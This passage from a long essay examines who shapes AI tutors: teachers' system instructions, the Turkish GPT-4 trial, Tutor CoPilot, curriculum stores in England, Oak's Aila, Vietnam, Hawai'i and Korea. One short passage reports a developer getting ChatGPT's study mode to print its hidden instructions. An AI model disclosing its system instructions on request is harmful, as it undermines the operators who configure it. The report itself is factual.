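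The educators' numerical ratings had been of little use before the training. Nine in ten were a 4 or a 5, the raters agreed no more than they would by chance, and they rated the plans with the lowest and highest index scores almost equally. The cause became clear from their written comments on the weakest aspect of each plan. Repetition was not among the researchers' criteria, but the educators mentioned it in about a fifth of their comments on plans written after the training and almost never elsewhere. The researchers had them rate the tutors' plans before and after the training, but not the plans used as training data. Those plans were all repetitive in the same way, so a few teachers reading a sample beforehand would probably have spotted the problem.

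## Instructions written after the model is trained

Teachers who had no part in training a model can direct it afterwards through system instructions. Google's LearnLM team argued in December 2024 that most decisions about teaching belong in these instructions. After more than 20 interviews with organisations that had responded to its first report, the team concluded in *LearnLM* that behaviour that is right in one setting can be wrong in another. For instance, a tutor for adults revising the night before an exam and a tutor for ten-year-olds starting fractions might reasonably respond to a right answer in opposite ways.

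The team also had practical reasons for training its model in what it calls pedagogical instruction following, the ability to teach in whatever way a written instruction describes. Fine-tuning a separate model for every use would be costly, and teachers and developers most often wanted a tutor that would run an exercise as they had written it and keep to the rules when a pupil tried to get round them. The training examples needed specific instructions because the model learned to ignore vague ones, which did not help it predict the next reply.

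A small experiment supports the claim that no single style suits everyone. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that advised 41 university instructors on their own teaching. One version asked short questions, and the other offered long suggestions. Less experienced instructors who were optimistic about AI preferred the questions, while more experienced and warier ones preferred the suggestions. The two versions ran on different models, which may explain part of the preference.

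Google's argument leaves the decisions to "the developer or teacher" without distinguishing between them. In many school products, the developer writes the instructions and the teacher never sees them. This approach therefore gives teachers more influence only if they can see and edit the instructions.

### Rules that a program can check

*LearnLM* divides instructions into hard and soft ones. A reply either meets or breaks a hard instruction, such as a 100-word limit or a ban on a certain word. A soft instruction guides style, persona or tone, for example by asking for a professional voice or for language that is easier for a non-native speaker. Tutors need both kinds. For the classroom, the paper gives "do not reveal the answer" as a hard instruction and "use a motivating tone" as a soft one.

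A program can count the words in thousands of replies, so developers can measure how often a model keeps to a word limit and train it to do better. But someone has to read a reply to judge whether its tone is motivating, and readers differ, as the experts who judged Google's earlier tutor did. Developers can have another AI model judge the replies, but its judgments then become the standard for what counts as motivating. Most instructions about teaching require this kind of judgment, which is also why they are harder for models to follow.

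Even an instruction as simple as "do not reveal the answer" leaves room for interpretation. Suppose a pupil must find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A tutor might write, "The line has the form 2x − 3y + c = 0, so put in x = −2 and y = 3 and solve for c." A program that searches for the answer would not flag this hint, yet only arithmetic remains for the pupil. Whether the hint gives too much away depends on whether the lesson was about arithmetic or parallel lines, which a teacher would know.

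### Teachers' material in a Turkish school

The parallel-line problem comes from an experiment at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared three ways of practising mathematics. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part, from grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic on the board, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam in which every question closely resembled one they had practised.

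Classes differed only in the practice stage. Some had books and notes. Others also had a laptop with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, whose instructions contained the problem and a request to tutor the pupil and follow the pupil's instructions carefully. A third group had the same chatbot with much longer instructions, including one or more correct solutions to each problem, common mistakes, and advice on how to respond to them. For example, if a pupil took the slope in the parallel-line problem to be 2, the chatbot was to warn that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

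Teachers wrote the problems, solutions and lists of mistakes. Özge Kabakcı, a mathematics teacher who had headed the department at the school and is one of the paper's authors, led this work. The researchers designed the template, which held this material and the general teaching rules. The tutor had to see the pupil's own work before helping, start with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution. On the scale of participation, this was collaboration, with a teacher on the research team and exercises based on the school's syllabus.

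| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Books and notes | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with teachers' material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.28 | 0.42 (48% higher) | 0.65 (127% higher) |
| Exam without help | 0.32 | 0.27 (17% lower) | 0.32 (no detectable difference) |

The teachers' material more than doubled practice scores and removed nearly all the harm that the plain chatbot did, but pupils who had it did no better in the exam than those who had used only books. The exam result should matter at least as much to a school choosing between a well-instructed chatbot and a textbook, though many accounts of the experiment stress the improvements.

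Copying probably explains the harm. Pupils' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" The researchers sent GPT-4 that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues reasoned that pupils who had studied the solutions would have caught the arithmetic errors, but those errors lowered practice scores about as much as errors in reasoning did. The reasoning errors also did no measurable damage on the matching exam questions, as one would expect if few pupils had absorbed them. Pupils with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the better-instructed one overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

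The second chatbot had both the correct solutions and rules against giving them away, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the solutions from that of the rules. The solutions are close to an answer key, which any textbook publisher could supply, while the rules are closer to a teacher's judgement. Supervision was also unusually strict, with a teacher and a member of staff watching each class to make sure that no pupil opened another website.

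Under one rule in the template, if a pupil gave the right answer without any guidance, the tutor was to confirm it and then ask for an explanation. The rule was clear and applied to every pupil, even those who plainly understood. The written instructions in the later Eedi trial did not fully settle what the tutor should do in this case. The published sample also contains a mistake that is easy to make when writing instructions by hand. It describes the pupil as learning about conditional propositions and then presents the problem about parallel lines.

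Gregory Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, built a tutor for his own course with colleagues and wrote its instructions himself. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, the tutor had to keep its replies to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try before it showed them anything. Kestin credits these rules for the tutor's success, because other developers had also given their tutors answer keys and those tutors failed. This is his own explanation, but it fits the Turkish evidence that pupils were copying.

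Alp Sungu, one of the three lead researchers in Turkey, has since studied the structure in which pupils use an AI tutor. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, combined an AI tutor with a mastery rule like the one in ASSISTments. The rule alone led more pupils to get three problems right in a row but did not improve their scores on a later test. Pupils who had both the rule and the AI tutor had the most promising later scores, though the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practised. The researchers concluded that the value of an AI tutor depends on a structure that makes pupils learn from their mistakes. A teacher can choose such a rule without writing any instructions for a model.

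### Getting expert tutors to think aloud

Good teachers make many decisions that they would struggle to write down. A group at Stanford University therefore had experienced educators say aloud what they noticed and why they chose a response, then turned the recorded reasoning into instructions for a language model. The group calls this method Bridge. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary instructions and fine-tuning pick up surface features of teachers' language but miss the reasoning behind it. In their earlier tests, Bridge produced more expert-like replies than either.

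The product built on it, Tutor CoPilot, advises human tutors and never talks to pupils. A tutor in a text chat who is unsure how to respond to a mistake can click a button to see three suggested replies. The tutor can send one, edit it, ask for new ones, or choose from seven further teaching strategies. Leaving the choice of strategy to tutors matters because, in the group's earlier work, models that weren't given a strategy repeatedly used the same few, while experienced educators used a wider range.

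The trial ran from 27 March to 17 May 2024 with FEV Tutor, a text-chat tutoring company, and a large school district in the southern United States. The researchers randomly gave some tutors access to the tool, and the analysis included 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6. Most of the pupils were Hispanic and from poorer families, and all had scored below grade level in mathematics. Pupils had to pass a short test, called an exit ticket, at the end of a session to go on to the next lesson. The company had already set this rule, and the tool affected only what happened before a pupil moved on.

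Pupils passed 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62% when their tutor did not. The pass rate rose from 56% to 65% for pupils of the tutors the company had rated lowest, and from 61% to 68% for pupils of the least experienced tutors. Strong tutors' pupils gained little. Wang and colleagues estimate a gain of 14 percentage points where tutors used the tool, which implies that tutors with access used it in only about three sessions in ten. Tutors with access asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often and relied less on generic praise. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

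The results for longer-term learning are weaker. The researchers had originally planned to judge the tool by an end-of-year standardised mathematics test, but they found no significant improvement in scores. A large effect was unlikely, since pupils often changed tutors between sessions and few spent much time with a tutor who had the tool. From the link between exit tickets and test scores, the researchers estimate that a full year with the tool might raise results by a very small amount, 0.024 standard deviations. Pupils' opinions of their tutors and of mathematics did not change either.

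In interviews after the trial, 18 tutors were mostly positive, but a common complaint was that the suggestions were "too smart" for the children and needed simplifying. The original educators had provided a way of reasoning about mistakes, but the tutors still had to use their own knowledge of each child.

### How OpenAI wrote study mode

OpenAI's instructions for study mode reach far more pupils than any of these trials. *Introducing study mode* (2025) lists the behaviours that the company wrote into them with teachers and other experts: encouraging active participation, managing cognitive load (the amount a learner has to hold in mind at once), developing pupils' reflection on their own learning, fostering curiosity, and giving useful feedback. These are all soft instructions by LearnLM's definitions. OpenAI built the mode with college students in mind. In the announcement, it does not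 state how many teachers were involved or what changes they could insist on, so it is unclear whether they helped write the instructions or only commented on drafts.

Teachers can read the model's instructions but cannot edit them. On the day of the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) tried several ways of getting the model to print its instructions and received the same text each time, so the text is probably genuine.

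There is no public sign that OpenAI has carried out its plan to train this behaviour into its main models. In March, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) still described study mode as running on system instructions. In August, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced reminders that steer teenagers towards study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut with homework, and "Study Hours", chosen by teenagers or parents, when the mode is on by default. It mentions no new training. Such reminders would presumably be less necessary if the behaviour had become part of the model.

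The company has tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries disabled, and two groups used slightly different versions of study mode. Students who used study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the test cannot show how much the teaching instructions contributed.

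OpenAI now also includes written instructions in a set of tools that education systems can use to adapt the model to their own approach to teaching and measure the effects. The University of Tartu and Stanford are studying these tools with nearly 20,000 Estonian pupils aged 16 to 18. The tools could give a ministry more direct influence over the instructions than an individual teacher has.

### What teachers can set in Google Classroom

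In June 2026 Google announced "teacher-led" AI activities for Google Classroom, which many schools use to hand out and collect work. *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026) describes activities based on Guided Learning, study notebooks in Gemini, and NotebookLM, a tool that works from documents the user has chosen. Teachers control some settings for these activities.

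| Setting | What the teacher chooses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A study guide, quiz practice or help with homework, for example | Google planned to introduce the activities over the following months |
| Materials | The class materials that the activity draws on | In the rival platform Moodle, the teacher has to upload them by hand |
| Pupils' screens | Whether to lock them to one tool during a lesson, such as NotebookLM or Guided Learning | Google's Education Plus edition or its Teaching and Learning add-on, and Chromebooks for the teacher and every pupil |

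Teachers also receive reports on how individual pupils and the whole class are doing with the material. They have some say over content because they choose the materials the system retrieves from.

The announcement lists no settings that let teachers control how the tutor teaches, such as how many questions it asks, how soon it gives an answer, or whether a pupil with the right answer may leave. Google, which develops Guided Learning, makes these choices. The reports may show a teacher that the tutor is holding pupils back, but the teacher can then only change the activity or stop using it.

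### Where written instructions fall short

Teachers who want more control can build their own tutor. April Crenshaw, who teaches precalculus at Chattanooga State Community College in Tennessee, did this in 2025 by customising ChatGPT. Every Learner Everywhere's *What a Faculty-Student Collaboration Learned Building an AI Tutor for College Math* describes how her tutor handled one problem perfectly and failed on a nearly identical one. She rewrote the instructions repeatedly without success. One of her students, David Escalante Gonzalez, saw that the model had trouble following several sets of instructions that all applied at once.

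The two planned a replacement with pencil and paper. Their program keeps a short set of basic instructions and adds others depending on what the student asks for, such as quick hints, step-by-step work or detailed explanations. In spring 2026, 91% of Crenshaw's students used it, and most came back to it, but she does not think other teachers need to build their own. The experience also helped her ask textbook publishers sharper questions about the AI tutors they sell.

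Even with careful instructions, some AI tutors give answers away, and a tutor can also withhold them when a student needs them. In tests for *LearnLM* in late 2024, experts played learners and talked to pairs of AI tutors that had identical instructions. In a sample of 203 of the experts' explanations of their preferences, 50 mentioned giving away answers. Most of those who mentioned it and preferred LearnLM's model praised its restraint, but one found it "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them.

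Long conversations probably make this worse, although the evidence is thin. The system instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows, so after an hour they are a small part of the model's input. *LearnLM* evaluates whole conversations, which averaged about ten tutor replies, and does not compare early replies with late ones. Products may also drop earlier messages. To protect pupils' privacy, Tutor CoPilot sent only a limited number of recent messages to the outside model. In pilot studies that tried five to ten messages, tutors preferred the suggestions based on more of the conversation.

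Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) pointed out at the launch that users could still get answers by switching study mode off in the middle of a conversation. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* reported that parents had no way to lock it on at the time. Study Hours gives parents part of that control, but teachers have no equivalent for homework. In Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive*, a keen student describes using the plain chatbot for speed on easy topics and a tutoring version only when stuck. That may be sensible for a strong student, but the Turkish pupils who asked for answers and believed they were learning were in a worse position to make the same choice.

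The hardest limit is that teachers know more than they can write, which is the problem Wang and colleagues tried to get round. Pace is one example. OpenAI instructed study mode to manage cognitive load, among other things, but when a writer testing it for Edutopia, a website for teachers, asked for help with calculus, it produced the equivalent of two pages of dense textbook prose. A teacher would have stopped much earlier, on seeing the student's face or the first wrong reply. To write that as an instruction, the teacher would have to specify what counts as too much, for which pupil and at what point in the lesson.

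### Whether newer models change this

Developers often reply that such problems belong to older models and that newer ones follow instructions better, which is partly right. When Google mixed its teaching examples into Gemini's post-training, experts who read the conversations preferred the result to the original model by an average of 13% on Google's preference scale, but the experts who had played the learners saw no substantial difference. Crenshaw and her student also found that answers became more accurate as OpenAI updated its models, especially in mathematics. GPT-4's 51% success rate on the Turkish problems is now outdated, and teachers writing instructions for school mathematics have much less need to supply the solutions.

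There is less evidence that a better model by itself teaches better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between students using GPT-3.5 and those using GPT-4, although GPT-4 does much better on reasoning tests. The paper suggests that the tasks rarely needed the stronger model's abilities. Both models are now old, and the comparison did not isolate how well they followed teaching instructions, so the result is only weak evidence against newer models teaching better.

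Making models follow instructions more reliably would also leave several of the limits in place. Pupils could still open another chatbot, and contradictions like those in Eedi's instructions would remain. It can even make a poor instruction more harmful. The Turkish template requires a pupil who gives the right answer to then explain it. This rule did little damage if GPT-4 sometimes failed to apply it. A model that always applied it would hold back every pupil who already understood, and the teacher would need access to the instructions to add an exception.

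## Who sets the curriculum content

A teacher's instructions mostly concern how an AI tutor should teach. They seldom specify which version of each topic to use, and when they don't, the model tends to use the version most common in its pretraining text. This causes problems when a country's schools teach a different version.

To work out 52 − 27, for example, many pupils learn decomposition, which breaks one of the tens in 52 into ones. Others learn equal additions, which adds ten to both numbers and so keeps their difference the same. A national syllabus might require equal additions while the model normally uses decomposition.

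| | Decomposition | Equal additions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Turn 52 into 4 tens and 12 ones | Add 10 ones to 52 (now 5 tens and 12 ones) and 1 ten to 27 (now 3 tens and 7 ones) |
| Ones | 12 − 7 = 5 | 12 − 7 = 5 |
| Tens | 4 − 2 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Common slip | Leaving the 5 as it was: 5 − 2 = 3 | Leaving the 2 as it was: 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Wrong answer | 35 | 35 |

Suppose a pupil who has learned to subtract by equal additions works out 52 − 27 and types, "I got 35." The AI tutor replies that the pupil forgot to change the 5 to a 4, when the pupil really forgot to change the 2 to a 3. If the pupil now makes both changes, the answer comes out as 15. A check for factual errors would not catch the problem, because the tutor's advice would be correct in a school that taught decomposition.

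### Where the default comes from

Suppose 95% of the worked subtractions in a model's pretraining text use decomposition and the rest use equal additions. The odds that the model continues with equal additions are then 1 to 19. An ideal predictor would multiply those odds by how much more often the context accompanies equal additions than decomposition. If the pupil mentions a country where equal additions is five times as common, the odds rise to 5 to 19, a probability of 21%. If the prompt also includes a textbook page explaining equal additions, and such a page is 200 times as likely to accompany that method as decomposition, the odds become 1,000 to 19, or 98%.

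These figures are invented, and real models only approximate such a predictor. Post-training also shifts the odds, especially if the raters all learned the same method at school. But the arithmetic explains why a small hint about the pupil's country often fails, while a page from the right book usually works. It also applies to languages with little text online and to word problems priced in dollars.

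*Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four general models on questions from Nepal's approved science and mathematics textbooks for grades 5 to 10. People who knew the curriculum marked the answers. GPT-4o gave examples that suited Nepalese pupils 98% of the time. Kimi K2 did so 80% of the time, although its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, is closer to Nepal than GPT-4o's. In grade 5 mathematics Kimi K2's figure was only 61%, with references to things like US dollars and Western holidays.

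Some questions made the task easier by asking for local examples, such as plants from the Terai, Nepal's southern plains. All four models are also now old. A more lasting problem is that the markers checked whether each step was correct but had no criterion for using the textbook's method, so a tutor could have scored full marks for teaching decomposition to pupils who had learned equal additions.

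*Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026) compares models' answers with those of real teachers and finds that the models overestimated both the benefits and the risks that teachers see in AI. The researchers attribute this to public debate in the training text and feedback from raters who were probably not teachers. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study compared only answers.

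### What retrieval can and cannot correct

Retrieving the textbook page may be enough for a pupil who asks how to do 52 − 27. It works less well for a pupil who types "I got 35", because nothing in that message would lead a search to the page on equal additions. The syllabus may also be too brief to help, since a line requiring "a formal written method" leaves the choice of method to the model. If the conversation moves on to something the page doesn't cover, such as why the method works, the model may return to its default method.

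Teachers can narrow the model's search by choosing a few class materials, as Google Classroom allows. The search can also be skipped by giving the model the relevant curriculum item each time. *COGENT* (2025) tested this with reading passages from three models, and the average score for matching the curriculum rose from 4.08 to 4.62.

A better source does not change how the model works out an answer. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, notes that training can make a model reproduce a pupil's method even if it did not reach the answer that way. Even the most advanced models in the review overlooked the flaw in 30% to 40% of nonsensical problems. The researchers worried that such a tutor might approve an unrealistic answer or correct a realistic one. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but a tutor for the pupil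 with 35 still has to follow the pupil's method as well as get the answer right.

### Turning the English curriculum into code

England's government compared several ways of giving an AI model the curriculum. The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* warns schools that a tool's training may not have covered the English curriculum. More than 60 people took part in the department's first AI hackathons in October 2023, according to its *Use cases for generative AI in education user research report*. The department then paid Faculty, a London AI company, to build a trial tool that marked the writing of eight- and nine-year-olds.

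A feedback tool built by the AI company Faculty had to match each mistake in a pupil's essay to a requirement in the national curriculum. The Department for Education's *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024) describes three attempts. In one, Faculty gave OpenAI's GPT models the full curriculum, but they often found no match, and the matches they did find were almost always wrong or inconsistent. In another, the tool searched the curriculum for relevant passages, which cost less but often returned irrelevant ones. The curriculum seldom describes the exact mistake a child makes, so the search found passages related to the subject of the essay instead.

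The third method worked much better and cost about a seventh as much as pasting in the full text. Faculty rewrote selected requirements as short pieces of code, each giving the type of error, the school year, a description, and correct and incorrect examples. For instance, the entry for contractions assigns them to Year 2 and gives "willn't" as an incorrect example. A similar entry for subtraction could give the method, the year and the mistake that produces 35.

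Converting the curriculum into code involves decisions about the curriculum itself. In the official text, contractions are compulsory but the example words are only guidance. The code doesn't record that difference, so a program treats both alike. The developers also decided which requirements to include. Eight educators helped them define what the tool should do and gave early feedback, and other teachers rated its comments on pupils' work. Most of the teachers were therefore consulted, while the eight educators' role was closer to inclusion.

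The tool's accuracy rose from 67% to 92% during January 2024 because its rules and error detection were refined. It was already matching errors to curriculum categories when it scored 67%, so the coded curriculum does not explain the whole increase. The test used 47 sentences with one error each, which GPT had written from the same coded requirements. The tool did slightly worse on longer texts.

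One published sample also contains a false correction. A child wrote of lying in bed "staring at the ceiling", and the tool recommended a comma after "staring", citing the rule on fronted adverbials, phrases that open a sentence, although this phrase came in the middle. A teacher would probably notice the mistake in one essay, but a shared national tool could repeat it in many classrooms before anyone corrected it.

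### England's content store

The trial led to the content store, a national collection of material for AI tools. Faculty won the contract to build the store in August 2024, and the Department for Education's *Content Store Contract* (2026) records an increase in the contract's value from £4.5 million to £6 million. Rankin (2025), in *AI's role in education*, describes the pilot version as "structured, tagged, and enriched" data that software companies could browse in an app.

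The Department for Education's *Licensing* (2026) lists the official bodies that supply the material: the department itself, the schools inspectorate Ofsted, the agency that runs national tests for younger pupils, the Education Endowment Foundation (a research charity) and Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes free lessons. It lists no exam board. An earlier notice on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site, warned companies bidding for public money that the department had no agreements with exam boards, although those companies had to use the store. This is a serious gap for older pupils, because exam boards set much of the detail that Google's workshop participants had complained tutors did not know.

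The store also lacks pupils' work, which would show developers the mistakes children actually make. The pilot held a small amount, anonymised and with parents' permission, but the minister Baroness Smith of Malvern said in an answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *Pupils* (2026) that the public version would have none. Oak's lessons partly fill the gap because their writers list common misconceptions.

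Faculty and three education organisations led the store's design. Faculty promised to engage schools, companies and exam boards, "and above all teachers, parents and students". This lets teachers comment on the store, but the Department for Education decides what goes into it and Faculty's team does most of the labelling. The department is now consulting on a new national curriculum and has a prototype of a digital version. If the official curriculum comes in a form that programs can read, teachers may at least be able to comment on the labels before companies build on them.

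### Oak's lesson assistant

Teachers had more influence on Oak's lessons. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) explains that Oak worked with curriculum organisations and that subject experts designed the materials to match the national curriculum and exam boards. Budai, in *Research and insights*, counted 10,941 lessons, all under a licence that lets anyone build on them or train software with them. The people who wrote the lessons followed Oak's guidance and had an influence that few classroom teachers could match.

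In September 2024 Oak National Academy launched Aila, an assistant that helps teachers write lessons and does not interact with pupils. Oak's document *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)* describes how it worked that December, when it ran on GPT-4o. The teacher enters a subject, age group or title. The program searches Oak's lessons once, a second model ranks the results, and the teacher can choose one as the basis for the new lesson. GPT-4o then drafts each section, under instructions that include a check for Americanisms. The teacher approves each section and can edit everything.

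Oak calls this keeping humans "in the loop", and here the claim is mostly fair, because a teacher sees the whole lesson before any pupil does. But while teachers can change individual lessons, they can't change the collection or the rubric. Every plan follows Oak's format, and Oak's rubric guides the AI models that judge the quality of the output.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports a randomised trial in 86 schools in autumn 2025. Teachers of pupils aged seven to eleven who could use Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, compared with 3.3 hours for those told to avoid it. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse. Aila featured in only about 7% of lessons, and use declined over the ten weeks. Many teachers preferred other AI tools, which the trial allowed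 in both groups. Aila is mainly for planning whole lessons from scratch, which teachers did not often need to do. Teachers could ignore the approved tool, even if its material was better matched to the curriculum.

### A model tuned for Vietnam

A 2020 dispatch from Vietnam's education ministry requires lesson plans to include objectives for knowledge, competencies and personal qualities, and classroom activities in four steps. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectED*, built a system around these rules. They started from Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model that schools could afford to run, and trained it on official textbooks, exam materials and 700 Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Unlike retrieval, this training makes the national curriculum part of the model's default behaviour.

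The researchers also trained the model on ranked pairs of answers. They collected candidate answers from several models and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to rank them for correctness, clarity, teaching tone and suitability for students. Because the textbooks were Vietnamese, it would have been useful to have Vietnamese teachers rank at least a sample and compare their choices with Gemini's.

The tuned model correctly answered 87.0% of 3,119 questions from Vietnam's 2025 national school examination, up from 80.9% before training. A version trained only on examples, without the ranked pairs, achieved most of this gain, reaching 85.9%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.5% with no special training. Doan and colleagues could not rule out that some exam questions had appeared in the training material. Exam accuracy is also weak evidence of whether a model's explanations use the textbook's method.

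Teachers have more influence when they use the system, where they approve or revise the objectives, the outline and the finished materials in turn. In a survey of 18 teachers, satisfaction averaged 4.7 out of 5 with these checks and 3.9 without them, even though the checks took a few more minutes. The reported preparation time is inconsistent. It is 15 to 20 minutes per lesson in one place and 30 to 45 in another, compared with three to four hours by hand. The researchers did not measure learning, and they acknowledge that experienced teachers may find the fixed sequence too rigid.

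### What teachers in Hawai'i wanted to check

An approved national collection helps only if it represents the pupils being taught. Hawai'i's public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture, but most of the text about Hawai'i that AI models are trained on comes from outside Hawai'i. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four one-hour workshops held in March 2025 with 22 teachers from two elementary schools on O'ahu. The teachers designed tools for auditing AI, that is, for systematically checking its output for harm.

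The teachers gave many examples. ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about Maui that pupils have to learn. A request for a local mathematics puzzle produced one about picking pineapples, a crop many of the teachers associate with colonisation. Chatbots told Hawaiian history from the US government's perspective. Generated pictures of classrooms looked decades old and showed only Polynesian children, although about a third of the pupils at one teacher's school were white. Human authors were also partly at fault, since the standardised tests these pupils sat mentioned snow days and basements.

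The teachers wanted a way to trace a source's genealogy, meaning who wrote it and who taught that person. Hawaiian stories and proverbs have several legitimate versions, so an ordinary citation is not enough to judge whether to trust one. As one participant put it, "It is just about who's your teacher?" The teachers also wanted a display of whose perspectives an answer included and left out, bright warnings on doubtful output, and a way for pupils to report bias.

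An audit like this can lead a teacher to drop a lesson plan, choose another source or decide not to use AI for the topic, and pupils can practise questioning what they read. The audit cannot change the model unless the company acts on the reports. Zhao and colleagues found that the teachers rarely talked about influencing the companies. They cared more about decisions in their own schools, and some feared that outsiders would misuse any Hawaiian material they put online. The researchers' design therefore keeps the reports in a local database under the community's control.

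Nobody has yet built the tool. Tracing sources would be difficult because models do not reliably record where an answer came from and many Hawaiian sources are not online. The teachers disagreed about who should run the tool. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. They also disagreed about the output, and some participants saw nothing wrong with the pineapples. Many teachers in Hawai'i have recently moved from the mainland, so teaching there does not guarantee knowledge of local culture.

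Still, after listening to the teachers in the workshops, the researchers gave up their plan for a general auditing tool for all of Hawai'i's educators. Few participatory projects allow participants that kind of influence.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

A ministry, like a company, can leave teachers with a finished product. In 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced AI digital textbooks that would assess each pupil's level, recommend exercises and show teachers the results. Private publishers built them to the ministry's specifications. The ministry chose to start with mathematics, English and computing and planned to add other subjects by 2028.

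| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The ministry approved 76 textbooks |
| December 2024 | The National Assembly voted to reclassify them as supplementary material |
| January 2025 | The acting president vetoed the bill, and the ministry let schools choose whether to use the textbooks that year |
| March 2025 | About a third of schools began using them |
| August 2025 | The Assembly, with a new government in office, passed the change of status into law |
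| Autumn 2025 | The number of schools using them fell from about 4,100 to about 2,100 |

Teachers received training, tried out prototypes and could help their schools choose among the approved products. They had no comparable say in whether to have AI textbooks, what the textbooks should do or how soon they should arrive. Teachers' unions objected to the rushed timetable, the insufficient training and the lack of evidence that the textbooks improved learning. They also worried about pupils' data and the cost to school budgets. Parents were concerned about screen time, and more than 50,000 people signed a petition to parliament.

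The legal status mattered because Korean schools have to use textbooks that the state has issued or approved, but supplementary material is optional. Reclassification also ended the guaranteed funding that textbooks receive. Even in the voluntary year, the choice often depended on the regional education office. Nearly every school in Daegu signed up, but fewer than one in ten in Sejong did. Teachers' objections contributed to the reversal, but it also required a parliamentary majority and a change of government.

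### Central control and teachers' discretion

Korea failed largely because it moved too fast, and its failure does not refute the case for a central curriculum. Children need topics in a sensible order, and teachers working alone struggle to keep that order from year to year. Pupils are also worse off when one teacher teaches subtraction by equal additions and the next by decomposition. Kelsey, who works for the English provider Ark Curriculum Plus, sees the attraction of a centrally resourced curriculum that provides "a complete, logical sequence of learning" and saves teachers planning time.

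Equity is another reason for shared material. In the Aila trial, the benefits were greatest for newer teachers and those less sure of their subject or teaching, who may also have the most to gain from reliable shared material. In Hawai'i, a Native Hawaiian teacher expected many newcomers to use a misleading picture "without thinking twice". One body can also check a lesson more thoroughly than thousands of teachers working at night. The Tony Blair Institute's *Generation Ready* calls for the government to make the content store its main channel for data that improves the accuracy and fairness of AI tools.

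The objection is that central bodies also make mistakes and are sometimes biased themselves. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes a set of training questions and answers that AI generated from national curricula. It warns that a model trained on such material may inherit or amplify a curriculum's biases, and that countries still argue over what their curricula omit or revise. A tutor that faithfully follows the approved history of Hawai'i will repeat any bias in that history. Kelsey also accepts that teachers have to adapt lessons to their own pupils, which no central author can do for them.

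For subtraction, the ministry or school could reasonably choose the method, and the teacher could decide when a particular child should depart from it. A child who arrives from abroad fluent in decomposition would gain little from learning another method. A teacher using Aila can make that exception before the lesson, but an AI tutor replies directly to the child, so its instructions must already include the exception. England's evidence on this is not yet available. The Department for Education's *Advanced Support Programme* (2026), which is helping five organisations use the content store until December, excludes AI tutors and chatbots for pupils. The department has a separate programme for tutoring tools and plans to share that programme's findings through the store.

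## Who decides what good tutoring is in tests

An AI tutor can use the approved method for 52 − 27 and still teach badly. Developers test models for bad teaching and use the results to guide training. They keep the version that scores higher and collect more data where it scored poorly. Google's team notes in *LearnLM* that ratings against a fixed standard suit this work because they are quick to run and point directly to a model's shortcomings. Some researchers make the test part of training and reward the model for its score, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did with their AI judges. Whoever writes the test can therefore influence every product built on the model, whereas a teacher who corrects a reply in class changes only that reply.

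Testing a tutor involves four jobs: choosing which qualities to test, writing the situations, playing the learner and scoring the result. In the case of our pupil with the right answer, whoever chooses the qualities decides whether the test covers ending a session, and whoever writes the situation decides whether the pupil guessed. The person playing the pupil decides how soon to get bored, and the scorer can judge only what the others have produced. Google, whose tests are the best documented, has hired teachers mainly to play learners and to score.

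### How Google tested LearnLM

For the model it released in December 2024, Google first asked software companies, educational institutions and its own product teams how they wanted to use AI for teaching and what problems they had run into. The LearnLM team sorted the replies into themes and wrote a scenario template with a subject, a learning goal, study material, a short description of the learner, an opening message and a list of things the learner should do. Team members then wrote scenarios independently and reviewed each other's drafts, partly for how well they fit the team's own teaching principles. Two of the writers had years of professional experience teaching students and training teachers. The team ended up with 49 scenarios across the main academic subjects.

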